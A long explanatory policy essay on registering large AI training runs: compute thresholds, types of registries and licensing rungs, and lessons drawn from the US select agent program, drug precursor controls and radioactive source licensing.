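# Registration of large AI training runs, and what it can do about misuse and the spread of models

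## What is a register of AI training runs, and what is it meant to do?

A register of AI training runs is an official list of the largest computations that companies carry out to build AI models. A company that trains a model using more computing power than a legal threshold must file specified information with a government authority and keep the entry current. Companies that do not file face a penalty. The aim is for the government to learn of powerful models early enough to act on the dangerous ones, such as those that could help with a weapon or a cyberattack.

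The idea entered policy debate in 2023. That July, *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) called for a confidential national register, and compared it to the registers that governments keep of companies handling nuclear material and laboratories handling dangerous pathogens. In October, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to tell the US government about very large training runs. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

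### Training runs, weights and who gets a copy

A modern AI model is made of layers of simple processing units, and numbers called weights set the strength of the connections between units. During training, a computer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. This computation is called a training run. For a leading model, the main stage, called pre-training, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts. Developers then refine the model in smaller rounds of training, some of which teach it to refuse harmful requests. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

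A large training run produces a file of weights. Anyone who has the file can run the model and, with some more training, alter it. So a model that took a building full of chips to make can spread by download.

Developers let other people use a model in two main ways. With hosted access, the weights stay on computers run by the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests through a chat application or their own software. The developer can log those requests, refuse some of them, fix a fault for everyone at once, or withdraw the model. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its R1 model in January 2025. Small companies and researchers can then study the model, adapt it (for instance, to a language the developer neglected), and keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the developer no longer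 sees what users do, and users can train the safeguards away.

The developer also cannot take the release back. Sites that host models, such as Hugging Face, can delete a file, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* rates as a significant barrier to casual malicious users, but a determined user can find a copy stored or posted elsewhere. Weights can also be stolen or leaked, although there was no confirmed public case of theft as of December 2025. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the best closed ones, which is why the difference between the two kinds of access matters so much for policy.

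### Why the measure is arithmetic

A register needs a rule for which runs belong on it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anything that measures above a fixed value gets more scrutiny. For AI, the usual measure is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. The unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, a single step such as adding or multiplying two numbers.

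The total is simple to work out in principle:

training compute = number of chips × operations per chip per second × seconds of training

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of one Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second. In a week it performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. A run of 10^26 FLOP, the size that triggered the duty in Biden's order, would therefore take one such chip about 530,000 weeks, or 530,000 chips one week, and rather longer in practice because chips seldom reach their rated speed. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these figures, lists Grok 4 as the largest known run, at approximately 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is equivalent to some 50,000 A100s running at full speed for a year. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that training compute for frontier language models, the most capable of their time, has grown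 fivefold per year since 2020.

FLOP, which measure the total work done in a training run, are easy to confuse with FLOP per second, which measure a machine's speed. Biden's order used both, since it also covered computing clusters that had fast enough networking and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster running at exactly that speed would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to complete a training run of 10^26 FLOP.

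Training compute, the amount of arithmetic used to train a model, matters because it is loosely linked to risk. More compute tends to reduce a model's loss, which is a measure of its prediction errors; researchers call these regularities scaling laws. Lower loss tends to bring greater capability, and a more capable model can do more damage if misused. Heim and Koessler stress that none of these three correlations is perfect, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". Capability can jump while loss falls smoothly, and risk also depends on who wants to do harm and how well society can defend itself.

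The connection between training compute and capability weakens further over time. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, found that scores on two benchmarks rise with compute, but that recent models such as DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4 beat older ones trained with the same amount. Better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that refinement after pre-training can add as much capability as increasing training compute 5- to 20-fold.

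The reasons for using compute as the threshold are mostly practical. A company about to spend millions on chips has to estimate its compute in advance, so the figure is available before there is a model to test. It is easy to calculate, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the model's design or data. Because compute is expensive, a high threshold also leaves out small firms and university groups. Heim and Koessler conclude that compute should serve only as a first filter to pick out models worth examining, and that tests of what a model can do should determine which precautions its developer must take.

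### Runs, models and developers

People use "AI registry" for at least three different things, and they differ in when the government hears and what it hears about.

A register of runs takes its entries before or during training, when the weights are unfinished and the developer can still improve its security or change its plans. However, an entry can contain little about what the model will be able to do, because nobody knows yet. Biden's order came close to this kind of register, since it covered "ongoing or planned activities" to develop models above the threshold.

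A register of models takes its entries before release. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) proposes one in which developers would report each qualifying model before public deployment, with its size, training compute, data, security measures and test results, and would confirm or correct the entry twice a year. Such an entry gives much more information about the model than an entry in a register of training runs, but it comes later, when the weights already exist and can be stolen, and the company may have been using the model internally for months.

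A register of developers lists companies rather than training runs. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) makes the closest argument for such a register, which is that rules for frontier AI should apply to large developers and not to particular models or their uses. A company's entry stays in force between training runs and gives officials someone to contact, but by itself it may not reveal that a new model is coming.

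A single law can combine these. Hadfield and colleagues wanted a register of models, but their first reason was to find out who was training them. Other proposals would register the machines. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) recommends registering computing clusters above a certain speed or memory, because a developer could otherwise avoid detection by spreading a run over scattered hardware. Such a register would show where large runs could happen, but not which runs take place.

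### From telling the government to asking it

Registers also differ in how much power they give the state. In *Capitalism and Freedom* (1962), the economist Milton Friedman defined registration as a requirement that people list their names if they engage in some activity, where the authority cannot turn away anyone willing to be listed. Licensing requires people to get permission first. Friedman opposed most licensing, even of doctors, but allowed that a list of shops selling firearms might help the police.

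For AI it is useful to set out five rungs.

| Rung | What the developer must do | What the authority can do |
|---|---|---|
| Notification | Report a single event, such as a run that crosses the threshold | Receive the information |
| Registration | File set information and keep it current | Penalise a failure to file, but not refuse a complete entry |
| Registration with conditions | File, and also meet conditions that apply to every run or model of that class | Penalise a breach, and in some laws strike out the entry |
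| Licensing | Apply, and wait for approval | Refuse, or approve on specific terms |
| Prohibition | Refrain from the activity | Punish anyone who goes ahead |

Radiation law already uses this kind of ladder. The European Union's *Council Directive 2013/59/Euratom* (2013) lets member states exempt trivial sources, such as small quantities of weakly radioactive material. Other users must notify the authority before they start. Operators of accelerators need either registration or a licence, and operators of nuclear facilities need a licence. Nobody may deliberately add radioactive substances to toys, food or cosmetics. Controls are meant to be stricter where exposure is larger or more likely, and where they would do more good.

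But laws use the word "registration" for different things. In the same directive, the European Union defines it as a permission, granted by a simplified procedure on conditions set for a whole class of activity, which puts it at the third level of the table, not the second. US pesticide law goes further and makes registration a licence. The Environmental Protection Agency's summary of that law, *Federal Insecticide, Fungicide, and Rodenticide Act (FIFRA)*, describes pesticides as "registered (licensed)" by the agency. We can therefore learn little from the success of one country's "register" about another's until we know whether officials could refuse registration.

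Proposals for AI range from notification to an outright ban. Biden's order required notification and a set of reports. Hadfield and colleagues wanted registration with few other duties, although they would have made it unlawful to use an unregistered model, and they saw the register as a possible foundation for licensing later. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) discusses requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and perhaps another to develop it, but warns that licensing could be excessive for the systems of the day. *Certified Safe* (2024) quotes Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Jason Matheny, then head of the research organisation RAND, supporting licensing before the US Senate. The strictest is a 2025 proposal, described in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, to ban training above 10^24 FLOP worldwide.

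### How a list could lead to less harm

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes the goal of compute-based rules as ensuring that frontier training runs are "known, risk-assessed, safe and secure". Registration makes the runs known, but it does not prevent anything by itself. The other aims depend on what the government does with the information.

Suppose a company plans a training run above the threshold, and the finished model might help an amateur make a pathogen. The company tells the government about the run by registering it. The government then sets conditions, such as testing the model for this kind of help and guarding the weights against theft. Officials or auditors check that the company ran the tests and filed accurate information. If the results are bad, an official issues a stop order, which either forbids the company to publish the weights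 or allows only hosted access to the model with strong safeguards. Fewer copies of a dangerous model then reach people who would misuse it, and fewer of those people succeed.

Any of these steps can fail on its own, and the following sections assess each in turn. The government may never learn of a run because the developer hid it, trained abroad or stayed just under the threshold. Hadfield and colleagues expected that most of those who complied would mean no harm, but they thought a register would still be useful because evasion would help identify the people who deserve a closer look.

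A register may omit conditions by design. McKernon and colleagues leave mandatory standards out of theirs because they consider safety testing still immature, and they present the register as a base on which a government could later build audits, pauses in development or tiered access to models. A register may also have conditions that nobody can check. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), no existing regime has an independent technical way to confirm that a company reported its compute correctly or disclosed all the runs it should have.

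Knowing that a model exists, having the legal power to forbid its release and being able to keep its weights from spreading are three different things, and a government can have any one of them without the other two. An authority could hold a complete and truthful file on a model and have no legal ground to stop the company from publishing it. An authority with the power to forbid release could use it in time, and someone could still steal the weights, or a developer in another country could publish an equally capable model.

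The last link is between copies and harm. Keeping the weights private does not rule out misuse, because users of hosted models can still sometimes get harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. How much a stop order achieves depends on the model's uplift, which is how much it adds to a person's ability to do harm beyond what other available tools offer. If an attacker can get the same help from a model that is already public, stopping the new one changes little. If the attacker's main obstacle is laboratory skill or materials, better advice may not remove it, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls it difficult to assess how much such material barriers still hold people back.

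## What has the US register of dangerous pathogens achieved?

When Hadfield and colleagues proposed an AI register, they included among their precedents the way governments track laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. In the United States, the Federal Select Agent Program has done this since 2003. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) handles threats to people, and the Department of Agriculture handles threats to animals and plants. Through the program, the government knows which organisations have declared listed pathogens, who may handle them, and what accidents they report. It does not know about every vial, and nobody can tell from the record so far whether the program has prevented an attack.

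### From mail-order plague to a law on possession

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with white supremacist ties, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to researchers. He posed as the head of a laboratory, and the supplier shipped the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when he phoned to complain about slow delivery. Police recovered the bacteria, but federal law did not prohibit private citizens from owning plague. Harris pleaded guilty to fraud over the order and received probation.

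Congress addressed the part of the problem that the case had exposed, the sale of pathogens. A 1996 antiterrorism law required the health department to list dangerous agents and regulate their transfer. From 1997, a laboratory had to register with the CDC before it sent or received a listed agent, but a laboratory that already had a stock and kept it to itself did not have to tell anyone. An AI register that covered only new training runs would similarly miss every model trained before it opened.

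In the autumn of 2001, someone mailed letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Investigators had no official list of the laboratories that held the strain in the letters, so they had to identify them themselves and collect more than 1,000 samples for comparison. That October, the USA PATRIOT Act barred certain people, such as those with serious criminal convictions, from possessing select agents. In 2002, the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act extended the rules from transfers to possession and use. Officials running the new program could decide how, where and by whom the agents were handled, according to CDC's *Federal Select Agent Program first annual report released* (2016).

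### How the program works

The program is based on a list of agents. Before adding one, the health department must consider its effect on human health, how contagious it is and how it spreads, whether treatments or vaccines exist, and any other relevant factor, such as the needs of children, according to a CDC notice in the Federal Register (2024). The department must review its list at least every two years. In 2024 the combined list for people, animals and plants had 68 entries, including anthrax, Ebola virus, foot-and-mouth virus and the toxin ricin. The agents that pose the greatest risk of deliberate misuse are classed as Tier 1, which carries extra security duties. About half of the registered organisations held at least one Tier 1 agent in 2024, the Federal Select Agent Program reported.

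A university, company or public laboratory that wants to hold a listed agent files a form describing the building, the agents, the people who will have access, the work they will do and the rooms they will do it in. Inspectors then visit to check that the form is accurate. The program issues a certificate only when the laboratory meets every requirement, and the laboratory may then do only the work the certificate describes. It normally has to renew the certificate at least every three years.

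Like US pesticide registration, this "registration" is really a licence, because inspection comes before the certificate. Most proposals for registering training runs would require only a filing, so we should not expect them to achieve the same results.

Registered laboratories must also keep their entries current by applying for an amendment when they want to add a room, a pathogen or a project. In 2024 the program approved 960 amendments that needed its review, and 551 of them changed the description of an existing project. The entry for a working laboratory evidently goes out of date quickly, and the entry for a model that its developer keeps refining probably would too.

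Each person who will have access to the pathogens needs separate approval. A unit of the FBI searches electronic records for legal disqualifications, such as a conviction for a crime punishable by more than a year in prison, a current indictment, unlawful drug use or unlawful presence in the country. Approval lasts three years.

A laboratory also needs the program's permission before each transfer or import of an agent, and the recipient must be registered for that agent. A few kinds of experiment need approval as well, such as giving a pathogen resistance to a drug when this could make the disease harder to control. The program received two requests for restricted experiments in 2024 and approved both.

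A registered laboratory must immediately report any theft, loss or release of a listed agent. Unregistered laboratories have to report too. A hospital laboratory that finds a listed agent in a patient's sample, for example, must notify the program and then destroy the sample, send it to a registered laboratory or register to keep it. The Federal Select Agent Program's *APHIS/CDC Form 4* gives such laboratories seven days to file the full form.

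When inspectors find serious or repeated faults, the laboratory can agree to a corrective plan, which the program monitors. A laboratory that declines has 30 days to fix the faults before it risks losing its registration. The program can suspend all or part of a registration, revoke it, refer the case to investigators who can seek fines, or notify the FBI of a possible crime.

### The figures for 2024

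The program published no annual statistics until 2016, thirteen years after it began. As of July 2026, the newest annual report in CDC's *Joint Federal Select Agent Program Reports* covered 2024 and had come out in September 2025.

| Measure | 2024 |
|---|---|
| Registered organisations | 230 (291 in 2015) |
| New registrations approved | 7 |
| People with approved access | 8,902 |
| People refused after the FBI check | 18 |
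| Inspections | 196 |
| Transfers approved | 231 (463 in 2015) |
| Thefts reported | 0 |
| Losses reported | 9 |
| Releases reported | 273 |
| Matters notified to the FBI | 14 |
| Registrations suspended or revoked | 0 |

Some of these numbers sound worse than they are. The laboratory recovered one of the nine losses, and the Federal Select Agent Program attributed the other eight to record-keeping errors, such as staff using up or destroying a sample without updating the inventory. The term "release" covers needlestick injuries, animal bites, spills and torn gloves, so it need not mean that a pathogen escaped from the laboratory. None of the 273 releases led to illness.

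Most of the known exposures to these agents happened outside the laboratories that the program inspects. Unregistered laboratories filed 190 of the 273 release reports, and they accounted for 876 of the 945 people given medical monitoring or treatment. One recurring cause is a technician handling a patient's sample on an open bench before anyone knows what is in it. The government learned of the exposures at unregistered laboratories only because those laboratories must also report releases.

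The matters reported to the FBI were mostly minor too. Nine were the losses already mentioned. Two were about agents that were found outside registered space or were missing from an inventory. The rest involved a trespasser who did not reach a registered area, a former employee connected with a loss, and a suspicious email.

The screening figures are harder to interpret. The 18 refusals compare with 4,210 approvals and renewals that year, a refusal rate of about 0.4%. Seven of the 18 people were in the country unlawfully, six had disqualifying convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment, and a court or other authority had ruled one mentally unfit. Four appealed and lost. So the check does exclude people Congress wanted to exclude, but nothing suggests that any of the 18 planned an attack, and nobody can count the people who never applied because they expected to fail.

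The program takes the small number of compliance problems as evidence that most laboratories follow the rules. That is plausible, but there could also be no revocations because the regulator prefers to negotiate. The count of zero thefts deserves more caution, because microbes grow. A thief can take a trace from a vial and leave an inventory that still balances, much as someone can copy a file without removing it.

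In 2025 the Federal Select Agent Program issued 164 final inspection reports and twice told a laboratory to correct a serious violation urgently. A lapse in government funding limited its operations for 43 days in October and November, and the share of reports issued on time fell to 88%, after three years at 100%. The delay was modest, but it shows that a register's checks depend on an annual budget.

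### Where the controls failed

The most serious case is the anthrax letters, which led to the 2002 law. In 2010 the FBI closed its investigation and concluded that Bruce Ivins, a vaccine researcher at the US Army's Fort Detrick laboratory, had sent the letters alone. Ivins had killed himself in 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. The evidence included a genetic link between the spores in the letters and a flask in his care. In 2011 a National Academies committee reviewed the genetic findings and judged them consistent with the flask being the source, but said that science alone could not settle where the spores came from.

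If the FBI was right that Ivins was the attacker, any register would have listed him as a legitimate user. He kept working with anthrax for several years after the new program began. A criminal records search is unlikely to flag an experienced government scientist, who probably has no record. To address this weakness, the program began in 2012 to require laboratories with Tier 1 agents to assess whether staff were suitable before giving them access, and to keep watching for warning signs afterwards. Colleagues may notice changes that a database search would miss, but there is no good measure of how often they do.

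A different failure came to light in May 2015, when a private company found live anthrax in a sample that was supposed to be dead. The sample came from Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah that irradiated anthrax spores to kill them and then sent them out for research. The irradiation had not always worked, and later tests had missed the surviving spores. Over about a decade, live spores had reached nearly 200 laboratories, including some in nine foreign countries. Nobody fell ill. Dugway was registered, but killed spores did not count as a select agent, so the shipments needed no transfer approval once the laboratory itself had judged the spores dead.

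In 2016 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, looked into this kind of error and found 21 cases between 2003 and 2015 in which laboratories had failed to kill a pathogen completely. The program had at first identified only ten, and has since tightened the rules. The CDC's proposals of January 2024 would also require laboratories to confirm their methods with data from their own tests. A register of AI models will face a similar problem if developers decide which models are too weak to report.

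Other samples had been forgotten. In July 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold room on the National Institutes of Health campus near Washington found six vials of smallpox from the 1950s. The CDC grew live virus from two of them. Only two laboratories, one in Atlanta and one in Russia, are supposed to have smallpox under an international agreement. The vials had been missing from every inventory for decades, including during the first eleven years of the program.

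This was an extreme case of a fairly common problem. Learn Laws' *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention Proposes Enhanced Reporting* (2026) reports that select agents have been found at least 100 times since 2003 at facilities not registered to hold them, or about four times a year. Typically a researcher had left and nobody had taken over the freezer, or a label carried an old name for the pathogen. The true number of forgotten samples must be higher, since the count includes only those that someone found and reported.

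Laboratories have had to report such finds on a form designed for thefts, losses and releases, which has made the finds hard to track. In September 2026 the CDC and the Department of Agriculture proposed a separate Form 6 and a clear duty to report any unregistered select agent immediately. Form 6 was still a proposal when the comment period closed on 9 November 2026, twelve years after the smallpox vials were discovered.

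The laboratory in Reedley, California, had never come to the program's attention. In December 2022 a city code inspector noticed a garden hose running through the wall of a warehouse that was supposed to be empty. Inside she found a company that made medical test kits, with about 1,000 mice and thousands of vials, some labelled with the names of infectious diseases. The CDC identified at least 20 potentially infectious agents from the labels, none of them select agents, but did not test the vials. A congressional committee later reported that one freezer was labelled "Ebola" and criticised the CDC for not testing.

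It is therefore unclear whether the company broke the select agent rules. If it held only unlisted pathogens, the rules did not apply to it, and a privately funded laboratory in that position faces little other federal oversight. Either way, the register played no part in the discovery. GAO had warned in 2009 that no federal agency knew how many high-containment laboratories the country had.

GAO has also questioned the program's independence. In 2017 it pointed out that the CDC and the Department of Agriculture both run laboratories that the program has to inspect. Each agency inspects some of the other's laboratories to reduce the conflict of interest, but GAO still found that the program was not structurally separate from the laboratories it oversees. An AI regulator would face a similar conflict if the government department that kept the register also trained or bought frontier models.

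A more recent audit found that federal agencies sold surplus laboratory machines, some subject to export controls, to apparent resellers between 2022 and 2025, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Watchdog Report Requested by E&C Leaders Finds Disposal of High-Risk Laboratory Equipment* (2026). The select agent rules cover pathogens and toxins, so buying one of these machines does not put the buyer on the register.

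### What it costs research

The best-known estimate of how much the program has hindered research comes from a 2010 paper by Beatrice Dias and colleagues in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. They compared the literature on two select agents, anthrax and Ebola virus, before and after the laws of 2001 and 2002. They counted papers, authors, new entrants to the field and collaborations between institutions, and compared the number of papers with the amount of US research funding.

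The field grew by most of these measures. More scientists published more papers on both pathogens, and more institutions worked together. But funding grew much faster than output, so the cost per paper rose roughly two- to fivefold.

It is uncertain how much of that increase the rules caused. After the anthrax letters, the government spent heavily on biodefence, and some of the money paid for buildings and equipment that would not produce papers for years. Such a sudden increase in funding would probably have lowered the number of papers per dollar even without new regulation. Papers are also an incomplete measure, because some of the money went to vaccines or to work that researchers could not publish. The study supports the view that select agent research became much more expensive, and it is reasonable to think that background checks, guards and inspections account for part of this.

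More recent figures are consistent with a continuing burden but, like the earlier ones, don't isolate its cause. Between 2015 and 2024 the number of registered organisations fell by about a fifth and the number of approved transfers by half. The three organisations that withdrew in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents. Having fewer registered organisations may improve security, since there are fewer places to steal from. But the decline could also mean that laboratories are avoiding useful work because of the rules. Those that want to register can wait a long time, and one application from 2019 was approved only in 2024.

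Scientists have complained about particular entries on the list. When the CDC asked in 2020 whether to drop several agents, six respondents argued that removing *Coxiella burnetii*, the cause of Q fever, would make it easier to develop vaccines and diagnostic tests for livestock. The CDC proposed to keep it but to remove three species of *Brucella*, which infect cattle, pigs and goats and were the agents laboratories most often registered with the CDC. So a list can be too broad for years before officials correct it, even if they review it every two years.

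Learn Laws puts the CDC's latest estimate of the paperwork at 8,919 hours a year for all respondents together, or about 39 hours for each registered organisation if they did all of it. The total is more than twice the previous estimate, partly because the agency had underestimated the work before. Buildings, guards and delays probably cost far more than the paperwork. A register of training runs that required only a filing would avoid most of those costs, but it would also do less because it would leave out the measures that cause them.

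### Why a clean record proves little

The program reports that since 2003, no laboratory worker has died and no member of the public has fallen ill because of work with select agents in regulated laboratories. There has also been no known attack in that time with an agent taken from one of these laboratories. Such attacks were already rare before the program existed, so their absence is only weak evidence that it prevents them.

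Suppose that without the program, attacks from registered laboratories would come once in 20 years on average, independently of one another. Over the 22 years from 2003 to 2024 the expected number is then 1.1, and the standard formula for rare events (the Poisson distribution) gives the chance of seeing none:

probability of no attack = e^(−22/20) = e^(−1.1) ≈ 0.33

So even if the program had no effect, there would be a one-in-three chance of the same clean record. The program would need about 60 years without an attack to bring that chance below 5%, the usual standard in statistics.

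The record still provides some evidence. Suppose someone in 2003 thought it equally likely that the program would stop every such attack and that it would stop none. After 22 years without an attack, that person should think it 75% likely that the program stops them all. But an all-or-nothing effect is the easiest kind to detect. If the choice were between a program that halves the rate of attacks and one that does nothing, the same 22 years would raise the probability that the program works from 50% to only about 63%.

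The assumed rate is little more than a guess. A single attack in 20 years is compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a true rate anywhere from one in about four years to one in nearly 800. If the true rate were at the high end, 22 years without an attack would be strong evidence that something had changed, but at the low end such a gap would be almost certain whatever the government did. Other things besides the program also changed after 2001. The FBI paid more attention to biological threats, while the biodefence boom gave more people a reason to work with dangerous agents, which may have increased the risk of another insider attack.

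Attackers can also bypass the register. In 2013 two people, in separate cases, mailed ricin to President Obama. Ricin is on the select agent list, but it comes from castor beans, so neither person needed a laboratory's stock. Such cases make the number of attacks from registered laboratories a poor measure of total misuse, even if that number stays at zero, but they do not show that the program fails at its own task.

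The case for the program is stronger where events are frequent enough to count. Each year it turns away 10 to 30 people whom the law disqualifies, and it receives hundreds of accident reports that help officials see which practices expose staff to pathogens. The trend in reports is hard to interpret, because a rise may mean more accidents or more honest laboratories, but officials would know much less without them. If someone mailed anthrax tomorrow, investigators could start from a national database of who is registered to hold it and who has access to it. In 2001 they had to build such a list during the emergency. Having the database already in place helps investigators catch an attacker, and may deter one who expects to be caught.

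A comparison with Britain does not settle the matter either. Under the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, a British laboratory must notify the Home Office before it keeps or uses a listed pathogen or toxin. The Act does not make it wait for a certificate, but the police can inspect its security, and ministers can order improvements, exclude a named person or have the material destroyed. This is closer to registration backed by powers to intervene than to the American licence, and Britain too has had no known attack from a registered laboratory since then. It did have an escape in 2007, when foot-and-mouth virus infected farms near Pirbright in Surrey. The virus most likely leaked from a faulty drain at a site where two laboratories worked with it, both under a separate government licence for animal diseases.

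## What do registers of chemicals, radioactive sources and guns show?

The US pathogen program combines a list of laboratories with inspections, background checks and approval of transfers, so we cannot tell from its record how much the list itself contributes. Registers of other dangerous items provide better evidence, because governments introduced some of their parts at different times, undercover auditors tried to get past one of them, and Canada abolished a gun register while keeping the rest of its gun laws. In most of these cases the list helped officials, but most of the effect came from something else.

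### Drug precursors

A precursor is a chemical that becomes part of a finished drug. In the 1990s most American methamphetamine was made from ephedrine or pseudoephedrine, which are also ingredients of cold and asthma medicines. Amateurs could make the drug but not the precursors, which required large chemical plants. Only nine plants in the world made them, according to Correctional News' *History Suggests Meth Epidemic is Controllable*, which drew on reporting by the *Oregonian* newspaper.

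Congress regulated the trade in stages. A 1988 law made companies keep records of bulk ephedrine sales and notify the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) of imports and exports. It exempted tablets because the companies that sold them had lobbied for this. Within a month, police found ephedrine tablets at an illegal laboratory for the first time, according to the DEA's *Methamphetamine Situation in the United States*. A 1993 law closed part of this gap and required distributors of the main precursors to register with the DEA, which could refuse or revoke a registration without proving criminal intent. The detailed rules took effect in August 1995.

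By then the DEA had already raided a major supplier. Under the 1988 law importers had to declare their shipments, and in early 1995 those declarations showed huge quantities of both chemicals entering the country. Investigators traced most of the shipments to Clifton Pharmaceuticals, a tablet maker in Pennsylvania. Undercover agents bought 20 million tablets from the company for $180,000. In May 1995 officers searched the plant and seized 25 tonnes of ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, according to the DEA's *Methamphetamine Precursor Chemical Control in the 1990's* (1996).

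In *The War on Drugs*, Dobkin and Nicosia (2009) compared the methamphetamine market before and after the government cut off this supply. The price tripled and purity fell from 90% to 20%. Hospital admissions related to amphetamines fell by 50%, admissions for drug treatment by 35%, and methamphetamine use among people under arrest by 55%. They found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime. The price returned to its old level within four months, and purity, admissions and arrests had nearly done so within eighteen.

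The raid and the new registration rules came only three months apart, so their effects are hard to separate. A series of studies led by James Cunningham credits the rules. *The impact of precursor regulations on illicit drug markets* (Giommoni, 2024) reviews all twelve of these studies, which cover 26 regulations in the United States, Canada and Mexico. Controls on wholesalers usually came before large falls in purity and hospital admissions, while federal limits on retail sales had little or no effect. But one of the largest effects followed an enforcement action in 2007, when Mexico closed a company accused of importing pseudoephedrine illegally. Treatment admissions then fell by 48% in Texas and 56% in Mexico.

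Most likely, the DEA learned where to look from the import declarations, and the shortage came from seizing the stock and closing the supplier. The register may have helped afterwards by making it harder for new distributors to take over. It also let the DEA penalize distributors quickly. In January 2008, the agency suspended an Indiana distributor of both chemicals immediately, without waiting for a criminal trial, and it later revoked the company's registration, according to the DEA's *Novelty Distributors, Inc.; Revocation of Registration* (2008).

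Reuter and Caulkins (2003), in *Does precursor regulation make a difference?*, were more sceptical about the early Cunningham findings. Hospital emergency departments recorded about a third fewer heroin and marijuana cases after the 1989 controls too, which rules on ephedrine cannot explain. The price series they used showed no rise at all in 1995. And they argued that the benefit depends on the whole course of the effect, not on its peak. Suppose admissions fell by half at once and then recovered in a straight line over eighteen months:

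total saving = ½ × 0.5 × 18 months = 4.5 months of normal admissions

That is a real gain, but a temporary one to set against regulatory costs that continue every year, and nobody had measured those costs.

The disagreement over prices weakens the evidence, since studies of illegal markets have to rely on scattered police purchases. But for 1995, several other measures moved together. Even in Reuter and Caulkins' figures, the share of men arrested in San Diego who tested positive for methamphetamine fell from 41% in 1994 to 29% in 1996. The case for longer-lasting effects is weaker. Cunningham's team found that a 2006 US rule on a chemical used to make cocaine had effects for up to eight years. Giommoni points out that Colombia changed its drug strategy around the same time, and that cocaine normally takes 18 to 24 months to get from the field to American streets, so an immediate effect would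 be surprising.

There is a better study of checks on individual buyers. Between 2004 and 2006, 35 states restricted sales of cold medicines containing methamphetamine precursors. They limited how much a customer could buy, most required identification, and 24 made shops keep a logbook of buyers. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) compared changes in states that had adopted the rules with changes in states that had not yet done so. The number of methamphetamine laboratories fell by 36%, and the study estimated that domestic production fell by about a quarter. But it found no change in the drug's price, positive drug tests or arrests.

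The likely explanation is that users switched to methamphetamine from Mexico. WRVO (2007) reported that some home producers also carried on by buying the legal limit in one shop after another, a practice known as "smurfing". Closing a third of the illegal laboratories was still worthwhile, because they are dangerous and leave toxic waste. But the precedent is discouraging for AI, because a customer check can work as intended in one country while the people it was aimed at find a supplier in another.

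Producers can also change their ingredients. The Department of Justice has announced the seizure of more than 300,000 kilograms of two industrial solvents on their way from China to Mexico, enough to help make nearly 190,000 kilograms of methamphetamine.

### Radioactive sources

Hospitals use radioactive material to treat cancer, and factories use it to find flaws in metal. Someone could also use it in a dirty bomb, which spreads it with ordinary explosives. Buyers in the US need a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) or from one of the 39 states that act in its place. International rules sort the material into five categories by how much harm it could do. Category 3 starts at the smallest amount that could permanently injure a person, category 2 at ten times that amount and category 1 at a thousand times.

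Since 2009 a national database has tracked category 1 and 2 radioactive sources. Companies must report each shipment and arrival by the end of the next business day, according to GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022). Category 3 sources also need a licence, but the database does not track them.

GAO, the congressional auditor, has tested the licensing system several times by posing as a buyer. In October 2006 its agents applied to the NRC as a fake business. They got a licence, altered it and got sellers to agree to supply enough material for a dirty bomb, as Government Executive's *Undercover officials get license to buy dirty bomb materials* (2007) and later GAO reports describe. PBS (2007) reported that the NRC responded by requiring face-to-face meetings with applicants.

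In 2015 GAO tried again with three applications under different company names, and two failed. On the third, an official accepted the applicants' assurances without looking closely at the business, even though GAO had not tried to make the site look like a working company, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *Investigators Fool U.S. Nuke Agency Into Providing Material for ‘Dirty Bomb’*. So inspections helped only when the inspector was suspicious enough.

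In its latest test, published in July 2022, GAO set up five shell companies and forged licences from images it had found on the internet, instead of applying for one. Two sellers shipped category 3 sources, which GAO's agents refused on delivery and sent back. A third order failed because someone recognised the licence as a fake, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation*.

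This was a failure to use the register. The government had accurate records of who held a licence, and an online system for checking them had existed since 2013. But sellers of category 3 sources did not have to check with the regulator, so a convincing fake licence was enough to buy one. GAO also warned that a buyer could combine several small purchases to reach a higher category. Two sources that are each six times the injury level fall in category 3, but together they are twelve times that level, which is category 2. A compute threshold has the same weakness if a developer can split its work into pieces that each fall below it.

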